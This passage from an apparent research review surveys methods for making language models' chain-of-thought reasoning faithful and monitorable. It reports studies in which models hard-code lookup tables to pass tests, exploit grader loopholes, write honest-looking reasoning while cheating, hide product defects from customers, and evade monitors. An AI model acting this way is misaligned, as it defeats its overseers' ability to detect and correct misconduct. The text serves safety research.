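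Later tests of FRODO gave mixed results. *CASE*, which proposes a rival method, applied FRODO to newer models and measured how often their answers changed when dots replaced their reasoning. On a set of science questions, FRODO raised the share of changed answers from 14% to 48% for Llama-3.1-8B but lowered it from 47% to 7% for Qwen3-8B. On datasets that the models had not trained on, a combined faithfulness score averaged 0.365 with FRODO and 0.366 without any training. FRODO also lets the answering model read the question, so the model can still answer without using the written reasoning.

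### Training on altered reasoning

*LIFT* (Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to a single model that writes its own reasoning. It grew out of FRIT, an earlier method that altered reasoning steps to make pairs of faithful and unfaithful examples. LIFT instead scores each altered step.

The model first answers a question with a chain of thought. A program then replaces one step with an irrelevant fact from the same subject area, and the model continues from there. If q is the question, r the original reasoning, a the original answer and r⁽ⁱ⁾ the reasoning after a change to step i, the score is

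sᵢ = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r⁽ⁱ⁾)

A score of 2 means the change made the original answer about 7.4 (e²) times less likely. Swaroop and colleagues keep altered chains that score between 0.5 and 8. Lower scores usually mean the model ignored or corrected the change, and higher scores usually mean the text is incoherent. They fine-tune the model on what it wrote after the change, giving more weight to chains with higher scores. They give the inserted fact no weight so that the model doesn't learn to write irrelevant facts.

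To protect accuracy, they add the correct answer to the end of high-scoring chains. This can work against the method's purpose when the original answer was correct. They selected the chain because it made that answer less likely, but the model then learns to give that answer anyway.

Scores nevertheless rose for all three models on all three tests. For Qwen3-8B on grade-school mathematics, the average rose from 0.58 to 1.33, meaning that replacing a typical step made the answer 3.8 times less likely, up from 1.8. On StrategyQA it rose from 0.09 to 0.45, but a typical replacement still made the answer only 1.6 times less likely. The models also became more sensitive to deleted steps, although the training had not used deletions. The comparison may overstate LIFT's benefit, because the comparison models had been fine-tuned on final answers alone, which could have taught them to rely less on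 their reasoning. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy, but Mistral-7B's accuracy on the mathematics test fell from 50% to 41%, and the margins of error do not overlap.

Akter (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, makes smaller changes to the written steps, such as swapping a plus sign for a minus, and trains the model to change its answer in response. Faithfulness improved by up to 70 percentage points over standard fine-tuning, but it was measured by sensitivity to the same sort of change used in training.

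A model that notices and corrects a mistake in its reasoning is doing something useful, but this lowers its sensitivity score, so a higher score is not always better. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, found that rewarding models for sensitivity to deleted steps or inserted errors could make their reasoning less informative and reduce exploration and self-correction. On unfamiliar puzzles and games, a Gemma 3 model got 37.0% right before training and 41.8% after training with an outcome reward. It got 34.2% right when the reward also favoured reasoning that the model could not cut short without changing its answer.

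Yu and colleagues instead shuffle the lines of the reasoning, without changing their content, and measure how much less likely the original answer becomes. Among correct attempts, those most sensitive to shuffling earn the highest reward. Accuracy rose to 46.8%, and when a hint changed the answer, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in 34.0% of cases, compared with 20.2% for the best alternative. However, a frozen copy of the untrained model calculates the score, so the reward depends on how the order of the steps affects that copy, and the trained model may use the steps differently. This is also a CoT reward, so a developer would have to check whether it favours concealment.

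### Hiding the question from the answer

*CASE* stops the answer's tokens from attending to the question while the model is running, rather than encouraging the model to use its reasoning. Attention is the mechanism through which each token in a language model draws information from earlier ones. The answer's tokens can still attend to the reasoning and, in multiple-choice tests, to the answer options. *CASE* combines this attention mask with fine-tuning on examples in which the reasoning contradicts the usual answer, the question contains a misleading cue, or the question is missing.

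The mask makes answers depend on the written steps far more than fine-tuning does. When *CASE* replaced Llama-3.1-8B's reasoning with dots on a set of easy science questions, 4% of the original model's answers changed. Fine-tuning alone raised this to 8%, the mask alone to 61% and both together to 64%, with no loss of accuracy. But the test partly guarantees a high score for a masked model, because a model that cannot see the question and has only dots for reasoning has little left to answer from.

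The mask also leaves an indirect path from the question to the answer. The model had access to the question while it wrote the reasoning, so its internal state at each reasoning token may hold information about the question that the text does not express. The model can still use those states when it answers, so a professor's guess could influence the answer without appearing in the written reasoning.

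Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, close this gap by having the model write its reasoning, then predict the answer from that text alone, with the question removed from its context. Reinforcement learning rewards reasoning that makes the correct answer more likely than reasoning from an untrained copy does. After training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 57.1% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 63.3% for a version that could see the question when answering. The difference was larger on MMLU, at 55.5% against 68.7%, but the restricted version did slightly better on a set of science questions.

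The reasoning also helped other models, including the much older GPT-2, predict the answers, so it is unlikely to be a private code that only the original model can read. Viteri and colleagues claim only that the reasoning is sufficient for the answer. The model could still settle on an answer while reading the question and then write a derivation to fit, and the textbook derivation of B would easily pass this test.

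### Changing the update but not the reward

Jia and colleagues change only how the model learns, and the finished model can still read its prompt. After GRPO assigns each attempt an advantage, the network processes the attempt again to calculate the gradients used to adjust its weights. The four methods change only this stage, called the policy update. No grader reads the reasoning, so the model isn't penalized for admitting to a shortcut.

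The **update mask** hides the prompt from the answer during the update. Attention assigns a score zᵢⱼ to each pair of tokens, and the method sets

zᵢⱼ = −∞ whenever i is in the answer and j is in the prompt

which gives those prompt tokens no weight. Suppose the model copied a professor's guess of 84 without writing 84 in its reasoning. The answer cannot see the guess during the update, so training cannot directly strengthen the habit of copying it from the prompt. It can strengthen only the connection between the reasoning and the answer. The drawback is a mismatch, because the answer can see the prompt again whenever the model writes new text.

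The **gradient mask** avoids the mismatch by letting the answer depend on the prompt as usual while blocking the learning signal from passing back through that connection. For answer-to-prompt pairs, the method replaces zᵢⱼ with sg(zᵢⱼ), where sg (stop-gradient) keeps the value but treats it as a constant when calculating gradients.

**CoT Gradient** leaves attention alone and restricts which tokens can change the weights. A layer of the network multiplies its inputs X by weights W and adds a constant b. With m equal to 1 for reasoning tokens and 0 for all others, the layer becomes

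Y = (X ⊙ m)W + (X ⊙ (1 − m)) sg(W) + b

where ⊙ means that m switches each token's input on or off. The output Y is the same as before, but only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the change in W. The answer still has an effect, because its learning signal travels back to the reasoning tokens that it drew on.

**FACT** (Faithfulness-Adversarial CoT Training) makes the prompt unreliable during the update. It calculates a small disturbance to the network's representation of the prompt, chosen to make the training loss worse:

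δ = ε · sign(∇L)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to that representation, and ε sets the size of the disturbance δ. FACT adds δ before calculating the update, so the model has to learn from answers that withstand distortion of its representation of the prompt.

The methods' computational requirements differ considerably. In the table, s is the number of tokens in an attempt, p the number in the prompt, n the number of attention heads, L the number of layers and d the width of the network. ℓ is the layer where FACT adds its disturbance.

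| Method | Extra computation grows with | Extra memory grows with | Works with fast attention software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update mask | s²nL | s²nL | No |
| Gradient mask | s²nL | s²nL | No |
| CoT Gradient | sd²L | sdL | Yes |
| FACT | (L − ℓ)sd² | pd | Yes |

Fast attention software saves memory by never storing the full grid of scores between tokens, but the two masks need that grid. The largest mathematics experiment allowed 1,024 tokens for the prompt and 10,000 for the response, which means up to 122 million scores for each head in each layer, about fifteen times as many as in the code experiment. Jia and colleagues found both masks infeasible at that size.

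### Arithmetic, code repair and unfamiliar hints

In the arithmetic task with the professor's guess, ordinary reinforcement learning and most of the four methods brought Gemma 3 1B to roughly 75% accuracy, which is what copying the guess alone would give. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses, though its reasoning seldom contained the guess. With each of the four methods, the guess appeared in the reasoning much more often. CoT Gradient also produced noticeably more right answers when the guess was wrong, so it seems to have prevented some of the copying.

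A "mention" in this experiment means only that the guessed number appears somewhere in the reasoning. "The professor says 84, so I will use that" counts, but so does an invented calculation that ends in 84, or an honest one if 84 is correct. Some of the increase may therefore come from models that now write their answer in the reasoning before giving it, without saying where they got it.

Better evidence comes from changing the number in either the prompt or the reasoning and seeing which change affects the answer more. Under ordinary training, the answer increasingly followed the prompt. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, the number in the reasoning mattered about as much as the one in the prompt, or more. FACT also improved on ordinary training, though less consistently. With these methods, the answer depended more on the written reasoning, whether or not that reasoning credited the professor.

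In the code-repair task, all versions of Gemma 3 4B learned to pass the visible tests with a lookup table. Their pass rate approached 100% on those tests but levelled off at about 32% on hidden tests. After ordinary training or training with the gradient mask, the model's reasoning almost never disclosed the lookup table. The update mask, FACT and CoT Gradient all made disclosure much more common, and CoT Gradient gave the steadiest results. The same pattern appeared in a 12-billion-parameter model.

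Jia and colleagues measured disclosure mainly with a rule that detected lookup code in the reasoning. They also asked a language model to judge whether the reasoning revealed the shortcut, and by that measure CoT Gradient led to disclosure in nearly all cases of cheating. In their published example, the prompt forbids lookup tables, but models trained with the three successful methods describe ordinary bugs, announce "a corrected version" and then write out a lookup table. Although the stated explanation is still false, a monitor could catch the lookup table by reading the reasoning. It could also catch it by reading the final code, where the same table appears.

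In the third experiment, Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B without hints on DAPO-Math, a collection of mathematics problems, and then added wrong hints to 1,000 test problems. This is a harder test because the model had no hints to disclose during training. They compared only two methods, CoT Gradient and ordinary reinforcement learning, which gave similar accuracy on problems without hints.

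Both models followed the wrong hints about equally often, so CoT Gradient did not make the model more resistant to them. As ordinary training went on, the model's reasoning revealed its use of hints less and less. With CoT Gradient, explicit acknowledgement stayed stable, and implicit verbalization levelled off at around 0.9 of the answers that followed a hint. If implicit verbalization again means that the hinted value appears in the reasoning, the 0.9 is weaker evidence than it seems, because all these answers match the hint and any reasoning that states its conclusion would count. The stable rate of explicit acknowledgement is the stronger result, because it suggests that the method preserved some openness about a kind of influence absent from its training.

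The gradient measures of faithfulness also improved, but they add little independent support because they track how strongly the answer responds to the prompt and the reasoning, which is close to what the methods manipulate. The rates of explicit acknowledgement and the tests with changed numbers are more informative. All of the models had 12 billion parameters or fewer, and the shortcuts were simple to recognize, so it is unclear how well the methods would work on a frontier model with a subtler shortcut.

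### Dependence without disclosure

Even a perfect version of these methods would not make a model disclose everything that influenced its reasoning. In the physics example, the user's remark could still bias the derivation towards B, and the derivation could satisfy sufficiency, completeness and necessity without mentioning the remark.

Closing the direct route could even make such derivations more common. If a model has learned to answer from its reasoning but is still rewarded for agreeing with the user, its reasoning has to end in the user's answer. It could write "the user prefers B, so I will say B" or a slanted argument for B, and both would get the same outcome reward. Zaman and Srivastava's mediation tests support this worry, since they showed that unacknowledged hints already influence the answer through the reasoning.

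The methods are still useful here because they make it harder for an influence to leave no trace in the text. Jia and colleagues note that changes to the update are compatible in principle with changes to the reward. A developer could therefore combine CoT Gradient, which encourages the answer to depend on the reasoning, with Counterfactual Simulation Training, which rewards the reasoning for naming what shaped the answer. Jia and colleagues did not test this combination.

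### Do larger models rely more on their steps?

Some tasks may produce this dependence without special training, because the model can only do them by writing out the steps. In October 2026, Xin studied one such task with 25 open-weight models (*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*). The model has to track the letters A to D in four boxes through a series of swaps, writing the full arrangement after each swap.

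Suppose the model has correctly written B, A, C, D. Xin changes this to D, A, C, B and lets the model continue. If the next instruction is to swap boxes 3 and 4, a model that relies on its written steps will give D, A, B, C. One that tracks the boxes internally could still give the correct arrangement, B, A, D, C. Because each arrangement follows from the one before, Xin could tell whether an answer was based on the edit.

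The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed the edit 16–18% of the time, and the 14-billion-parameter ones 97–100%. Reliance also rose with size in the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. It had a correlation of 0.99 with the models' accuracy at tracking the boxes. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since a model that cannot track the boxes cannot follow an edit correctly either. Xin therefore also looked only at problems where the model's own steps were correct up to the edit. The gap narrowed but remained, with the smallest post-trained Qwen3 model following 44% of edits and the largest nearly all of them. Post-training made little difference once models had at least 4 billion parameters.

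These results seem to contradict Lanham and colleagues, who found in 2023 that a larger model relied less on its reasoning in most of their tasks. The results probably differ because only some tasks require written steps. Lanham's larger model could answer many of its questions directly. In Xin's task, no capable model did better than chance without written steps when there were four or more swaps. With only two swaps, accuracy without written steps rose from 9% for the smallest post-trained Qwen3 model to 58% for the largest, so the larger models already needed the steps less on the easiest problems.

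Xin tested one artificial task, with models of up to 14 billion parameters and Qwen3's extended reasoning switched off. Frontier models can do far more without written steps, as the British tests of GPT-6 Astra showed, so a task that forces a small model to write out its steps may not force a large one to. A model of any size can copy a professor's guess without written steps. Making the problem harder gives a model more reason to take shortcuts like this, but it still doesn't need to write down that it copied.

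## Training for reasoning that a monitor can use

A developer who cannot get a model to disclose everything that shaped its answer may settle for reasoning that lets a monitor predict what the model does. This is a weaker aim than faithfulness, and ordinary training sometimes partly achieves it by accident.

### What ordinary reinforcement learning does

In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that training with outcome rewards made reasoning more faithful at first, but the gains then levelled off. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, asked how general this pattern is. They trained two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, on mathematics, code, science questions and instruction following, using tasks that a program can check. They did not reward monitorability. Their main measure was g-mean², the monitor's recall multiplied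 by its specificity, mostly on questions with planted hints.

The early rise occurred in most settings, but its size depended on the training data. Over the first 300 steps, g-mean² rose by up to 0.17 with instruction-following tasks, 0.11 with mathematics and 0.06 with science. Over the next 500 steps, training on a mixture of all four task types raised it by another 0.09, while training on mathematics alone lowered it by 0.04. The early gains are measured from the starting model to each run's best early checkpoint, so they are overstated if scores fluctuate.

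Instruction-following data also helped when it came last. Training on the other three domains first and then on instruction following gave higher peak monitorability than training on all four domains at once (0.57 against 0.50 for the DeepSeek model, 0.64 against 0.63 for Qwen), though the models trained in sequence also trained for longer. Training on instruction following alone made the DeepSeek model easier to monitor even though its task performance dropped substantially, so better task performance did not explain the gains.

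A less welcome result was that checkpoints with higher scores tended to attend more to the prompt, both while reasoning and while answering, and their answers attended less to the reasoning. Xiong and colleagues warn of a "false sense of monitorability", since a model could readily mention a hint without its answer depending on what it wrote. They also altered the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and checked whether the answer followed. For Qwen, this measure rose and fell with g-mean² on most tasks, but for the DeepSeek model the agreement was less consistent.

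The DeepSeek model averaged 0.39 after training on easy mathematics problems and 0.21 after training on hard ones, probably because it rarely solved the hard ones and so had little to learn from. Raising the maximum response length during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered the average from 0.36 to 0.29.

That last result differs from OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning is easier to monitor, which may be because the two studies varied different things. OpenAI varied how long a trained model thinks, whereas Xiong and colleagues varied the limit on thinking length during training, and they suspect that a loose limit encourages rambling. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) also describes a family of models whose pretraining compute varied a hundredfold. At a given level of capability, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was generally easier to monitor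 than a larger one that reasoned briefly. Using the smaller model took more computation per answer and slightly reduced capability. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of the middle sizes was far off the trend.

A developer can also make a model easier to monitor without retraining it, by asking follow-up questions. When OpenAI asked its models questions such as whether they had used the hint in a meaningful way, monitoring improved, especially if the models had reasoned only briefly at first. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw the follow-up answer without the reasoning behind it.

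None of this is guaranteed to hold for larger models, which Pachocki and colleagues expect to be harder to monitor. They base this on what models can do without a chain of thought and how well models can control one, and they call both proxies imperfect.

### What a monitor needs from the text

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, worked out what reasoning must contain for a monitor to benefit from reading it. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output and Y the property of interest, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. They assume that Y depends only on the output and perhaps the prompt. If δ is the accuracy the best possible monitor gains by reading the reasoning as well as the prompt, then

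0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

where I(Y; Z | X) is the information the reasoning gives about the property beyond what the prompt gives. That information is one part of what the reasoning reveals about the output:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

If the reasoning reveals nothing about the output, both parts are zero and the monitor gains nothing. But reasoning can reveal a lot about the output and still not help the monitor. For example, a model might write at length about how it will name its variables, which helps predict the program's text but not whether the program cheats.

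Real monitors perform worse than the best possible one for two reasons. A monitor may misread what the reasoning implies about the output, or it may misjudge whether a given output has the property. Anwar and colleagues call the first problem the information gap and the second elicitation error. A model that monitors itself has no information gap, so it may be the best reader of its own private code.

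Because a developer often doesn't know in advance which property will matter, they propose rewarding information about the output as a whole. GRPO already samples several attempts at each prompt, so the reward for attempt i can use all of them:

rᵢ = log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log( (1/K) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ) )

The first term is the log-probability the model π gives its output after its own reasoning. The second is the log of the output's average probability after each of the K pieces of reasoning in the group. Suppose K is 4 and an output has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the others. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the reasoning were so vague that the output was equally likely after all four pieces, the reward would be zero. In practice, the result is divided by the output's length.

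In the physics question, "The user favours B, so I will go with B" and the textbook derivation of B both make the answer B nearly certain, so they earn the same reward. The reward therefore encourages a model to reveal what it is going to do, but not why. Anwar and colleagues themselves doubt that their analysis covers properties of the process that produces an output.

Cheating on tests is a better fit because the cheating appears in the output. They trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models in three settings, each with a loophole. In the first, code had to pass two visible tests, while a third was hidden. In the second, a mathematics task, the grader accepted any negative number. In the third, the model had to translate theorems into the formal language Lean, and any statement that compiled earned the reward, even a trivial one.

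On the mathematics and Lean tasks, monitor accuracy fell sharply even when training used only the task reward and no monitor. The models wrote work that looked honest and then used the loophole. The mathematics prompt had hinted at the loophole so that the model would find it. These results show that reasoning can become less informative even when nobody grades it. Adding a reward for looking innocent to a monitor made the problem worse on all three tasks.

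Adding the information reward on top of both kept monitor accuracy high. The model stopped cheating on the code task, never started on the mathematics task, and cheated less in Lean. On the code and mathematics tasks, monitor accuracy ended close to that of a comparison run that used the correct verdicts to reward the model whenever the monitor was right.

A language model also rated how completely the reasoning accounted for the answer, on a scale from 0 to 4.

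| Rewards | Code | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

A judge who rates completeness can reward a convincing cover story. In the mathematics column, pressure from the monitor raised the rating by more than a point while the model was learning to fool that monitor.

A model could also game the information reward by repeatedly writing its answer in its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues tested this by training gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, in some runs with a prompt saying that the evaluator favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable. In those runs, 55.1% of the chains of thought contained the answer at least twice, compared with 3.8% under an ordinary prompt. The average information estimate was also about a quarter higher, a difference they consider too small to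 matter. A judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of cases.

### Repairing reasoning without a monitor

In a follow-up, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) turned the information reward into a separate training stage that uses no task reward, labels or monitor. They required training to improve the least monitorable reasoning and not just the average, to leave useful behaviour mostly unchanged, and not to make the model better at manipulating its chain of thought.

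To meet the first requirement, they cap the reward at the 75th percentile of each group, so the model gains nothing by making its clearest reasoning even clearer. For the second, they limit how far the model's outputs may move from those of the original model given the same prompt and reasoning:

maximize R_MI subject to D_χ²( π(O | X, Z) ‖ π_ref(O | X, Z) ) ≤ ε

Here R_MI is the capped information reward, π_ref is the original model, D_χ² measures the distance between distributions and ε is the amount of change allowed. The limit also discourages private codes, in which an odd phrase comes to stand for a particular output. Training could otherwise raise the reward by creating such codes, because the reward is calculated from the model's own probabilities. Under the limit, a phrase has to keep leading to roughly the same outputs as before.

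The model can satisfy this objective by revealing what it was already doing or by switching to behaviour that its reasoning describes better. The objective does not distinguish between the two, and both occurred in the experiments.

The most demanding test started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to cheat on the code task and hide the cheating from a monitor.

| Model | Cheats | Genuine solutions | Monitor's recall | False alarms |
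|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Information reward without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

In 1,000 attempts, the monitor would have missed about 850 cheats before the repair and about 170 after it. Most of that improvement comes from the model cheating less, and the monitor still missed nearly two thirds of the cheats that remained. The comparison with longer reasoning shows that extra words alone don't produce the effect. The last row shows that without the limit, more than two thirds of the attempts were neither cheats nor genuine solutions.

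A second test used a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to hide product defects from customers. It was trained on synthetic documents about concealment, then on others about a monitor that would have it shut down if it reasoned about concealing. The repair reduced the share of replies that denied a defect from 55.6% to 24.5%. The monitor caught 39.5% of the denials before the repair and 93.1% of those that remained after it. The repair was still far from complete, since the model had denied defects less than 1% of the time before any of this training.

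The third test applied the repair to reasoning that a length penalty had shortened. Training gpt-oss-120b with the penalty for 200 steps lowered its average rating for completeness and legibility on GPQA Diamond from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The repair recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. On competition mathematics, which the repair training did not include, it recovered only 24%, and simply rewarding longer reasoning did about as well.

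The method also helped with undamaged models. It made a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's partial reasoning a better predictor of whether its response to a harmful request would be safe. On one set of such requests, a monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe responses) rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, although the reasoning became shorter.

The evidence that training made the reasoning more faithful is reasonable where the training undid concealment, but thin elsewhere. On the code and customer-support tasks, cutting the reasoning short changed the output more than it had before training, and the output agreed more often with what the model had written. Before training, the cheating model often described a general solution and then hard-coded the test answers. It did this less after training. Removing copied answers from the reasoning barely affected the monitors.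 On the harmful requests, however, the measured influence of the reasoning on the output did not increase. In a separate test on ethics questions with a cue, the share of chains of thought containing a passage that clearly moved the answer rose from 24% to 32%, but the margins of error overlapped widely.

Anwar and colleagues checked the third requirement with CoT-Control, a set of tasks OpenAI uses to measure how well models follow instructions about their own reasoning. Shorter reasoning has fewer chances to break an instruction, so they adjusted the scores for length. The original gpt-oss-120b complied 3.2% of the time, the shortened version 6.1%, and the repaired versions 6.0% or 7.0%, depending on ε. The repair added little or no controllability, but it did not remove what the length penalty had added. The test covers one setting and measures only obedience to instructions. It is not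 yet known whether the repaired models would relearn concealment under further training or under a deliberate attempt to evade a monitor.

### Training a model to report what influenced it

The information reward leaves out questions about whether something added to the prompt influenced the response. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) address these questions in *Learning to Be Monitored*, starting with a flaw in how researchers score monitors on them.

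Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 80 of 100 runs with a hint and 40 of 100 without it. In the simplest case, the hint caused 40 of the 80 answers and the model would have given the other 40 anyway. A monitor reads the reasoning behind the 80 and flags 48 as influenced. Those 48 could include as few as 8 of the answers the hint caused or as many as all 40, so the monitor's recall on them could be anything from 20% to 100%. More runs would not narrow this range.

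In general, let p₁ and p₀ be the rates of the target behaviour with and without the added material, R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, and T the share of target responses that the monitor flags. Then the causal recall r lies between these bounds:

max(0, (T + R − 1)/R) ≤ r ≤ min(1, T/R)

OpenAI's usual measure of sensitivity is the upper bound. The two bounds are equal when the behaviour never occurs without the added material. OpenAI researchers independently published equivalent bounds in October 2026. Fu and colleagues multiply each bound by specificity to get two scores, and a training method should improve both.

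Their training data pairs ordinary prompts with versions that add relevant evidence, a suggested answer, pressure to underperform or an incentive to deceive. They tried three methods on Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Mistral Small 3.2-24B.

In supervised fine-tuning, a frozen copy of the model receives private guidance to explain how it used or rejected the added material. Another model screens the results, and the model being trained learns to write the same text without the guidance.

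**On-policy self-distillation** lets the model write its own reasoning. The frozen copy then rates every token twice, with and without the guidance, and the model moves towards a blend of the two sets of probabilities:

q_mix = (1 − α) q_public + α q_private

Only the reasoning tokens count, so the method doesn't train the answers directly.

**Reinforcement learning** bases its reward on two judgements from a larger Qwen model. In separate calls, the model judges whether the answer shows the target behaviour and whether the reasoning cites the added material as a reason for that behaviour. The reward is +4 if both are true, −2 if only one is, and 0 if neither is.

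The tests used twelve tasks from MonitorBench, a separate benchmark, and three monitors that were not part of training. Three models, three methods and three monitors gave 27 comparisons. The upper score rose in all 27 and the lower score in 26. The lower scores below are out of 100, with gpt-oss-120b as the monitor.

| Model | Before | Fine-tuning | Self-distillation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
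| Qwen3.5-4B | 69.4 | 78.2 | 72.9 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.3 | 72.3 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.2-24B | 36.6 | 50.6 | 45.8 | 61.6 |

Fine-tuning ran for four times as many passes over the data and was tuned more carefully, so the table is a poor guide to which method is best. The averages also hide some reversals. On logic questions with a suggested answer, self-distillation raised the 4-billion-parameter model's upper score by 12 points and lowered its lower score by 6, so its causal recall may have improved or worsened.

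In one example prompt, a product manager has to market a VPN app that secretly collects user data. Downloads and a promotion depend on highlighting privacy. Qwen3.5-9B wrote that it must refuse to deceive people for the sake of downloads, then advertised the app's privacy anyway. After each kind of training, it still advertised privacy but gave the pressure for downloads as its reason. The monitors flagged the original reasoning in 1 of 12 judgments and flagged all of the trained versions.

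The reinforcement learning reward is seriously flawed, however, because it depends on whether the answer matches the target, not on whether the added material caused the match. In the example of 80 hinted answers, a truthful model would credit the hint 40 times, earning 160, and report reaching the answer independently 40 times, losing 80, for a net reward of 80. A model that credited the hint whenever its answer matched would earn 320. The problem is worst for suggested answers, which a model often reaches on its own, and milder for deliberate underperformance.

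Both scores would miss this failure. If a model credits the hint exactly when its answer matches, T is 1, both bounds equal 1 and specificity is perfect. Specificity counts only responses that don't show the target behaviour, so it leaves out the 40 false confessions. Fu and colleagues say that higher scores do not establish better faithfulness. The same reward gives +4 for deceiving someone and admitting the motive, but nothing for ignoring the pressure and being honest, so a developer would need to keep it out of a model's general training.

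They did not test for manipulation. MonitorBench includes instructions to conceal relevant information and to avoid detection, but they left both out.

### Does the signal reveal what the monitor looks for?

A model can learn to satisfy a monitor only if training gives it some information about what satisfies the monitor. The methods differ a good deal in how much they give.

| Method | Source of the signal | What it reveals about a monitor |
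|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Task results | Nothing |
| Reward for correct verdicts | A fixed monitor and known labels | What leads that monitor to the right verdict |
| *Monitorability Is Trainable* | The model's own probabilities | Nothing |
| Fine-tuning and self-distillation in *Learning to Be Monitored* | A guided copy of the model | The kind of explanation wanted |
| Reinforcement learning in *Learning to Be Monitored* | A fixed judge's verdicts | What that judge accepts as an admission |

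Revealing what a monitor looks for is not always harmful, because a model that would learn to hide suspicious reasoning when penalized for it can learn to include admissions when a judge rewards them. A useful way to check for conflicting rewards is to see whether a truthful account would lose points that a false one would keep. The judge in *Learning to Be Monitored* fails this check whenever the model reached the hinted answer independently. The fine-tuning and self-distillation methods avoid this problem because their guidance also covers material that the model rejected or did not need. The gains from reinforcement learning carried over to monitors from other model families, so the models had learned more than one judge's quirks, but a stock admission would carry over just as well.

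The information reward passes the check in the code task, since an honest plan to hard-code the answers makes the resulting program easy to predict. It doesn't train the model to optimize for a particular monitor, and the evidence that it avoids manipulation, though limited, is better than for the guided methods. It is the safer choice for a developer worried about misconduct that shows up in the output. But it does little to help a developer find out whether the user's opinion led the model to answer B. The guided methods are more promising for that purpose, provided that the developer also counts false confessions on questions where the model would have answered B anyway.

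## Training with listeners and verifiers

In some training games, a second model has to finish the first model's reasoning or judge whether its solution is right, rather than only monitor the reasoning. These games are meant to get the first model to write down more of what matters by requiring its reasoning to work for another reader.

### Rewarding reasoning that others can finish

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, propose a method called REMUL. It rests on the hypothesis that reasoning other models can follow will also be more faithful. The model in training, the speaker, answers a question with a chain of thought. A program keeps the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the lines and gives each partial text to three listeners, along with the question. The listeners are models of about the speaker's size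 from three different families. They continue the reasoning to an answer of their own without seeing the speaker's, and the reward counts the matches:

r = Σ over listeners Σ over cuts 1[listener's answer = speaker's answer]

With three listeners and three cuts, the maximum reward is 9 points. Suppose the speaker answers B, and one listener reaches B from the first quarter of the speaker's reasoning, two from the first half, and all three from the first three quarters. The reward is then 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. If the first quarter had set out the deciding facts, all nine continuations might have ended in B.

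This reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so a speaker that leads every listener to the same wrong answer also earns 9. Sivakumaran and colleagues first tried adding 3 points for a correct answer, but a persuasive wrong attempt could still earn 9 points, while a correct one that only three continuations could follow would earn 6. The combined reward improved neither accuracy nor hint attribution, the share of changed answers for which the model cites the hint. The full method therefore first trains the speaker on the listeners' reward alone, then fine-tunes it on correct answers, computing the loss on the answer but not the reasoning.

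They trained on 1,250 questions and tested on four other sets of logic and multi-step reasoning problems. The table gives the average changes for Qwen3-14B. The first two columns are in percentage points. The last two use the area over the curve (AOC) from the early-answering and inserted-mistake tests, where a higher AOC means the answer depends more on the reasoning.

| Reward | Accuracy | Hint attribution | Early answering | Inserted mistakes |
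|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | +2.8 | −2.3 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Listeners only | −3.2 | +4.1 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| Both in one reward | −1.5 | −2.2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mentioning hints | −4.9 | +12.6 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Full method | +1.8 | +2.5 | +0.03 | +0.03 |

Rewarding the model directly for mentioning hints raised hint attribution the most, but it lowered accuracy and both measures of how much the model relied on its written reasoning. Training with listeners raised hint attribution less, but its reward never involved hints, so that gain is more interesting if it is real.

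The evidence for that gain is weak. On the smallest test set, Qwen3-14B cited the hint in 34 of 60 changed answers before training and 35 of 59 after. On another, the count went from 63 of 100 to 64 of 99. Most of the data comes from a set of logic puzzles with about 1,250 changed answers, where the rate rose from 67.3% to 70.1%, an increase of about one and a half standard errors. The other speaker, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, also gained 2.5 points on average, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

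The measure is also lenient. A program searches the reasoning for phrases such as "you think", "I agree" and "hint", so "You think it's A, but let me check" counts as citing the hint. Because the hint always names the correct answer, the test doesn't show whether the model would admit to following a wrong one. After training, the model changed its answer to match the hint in 41.8% of cases, up from 38.6%.

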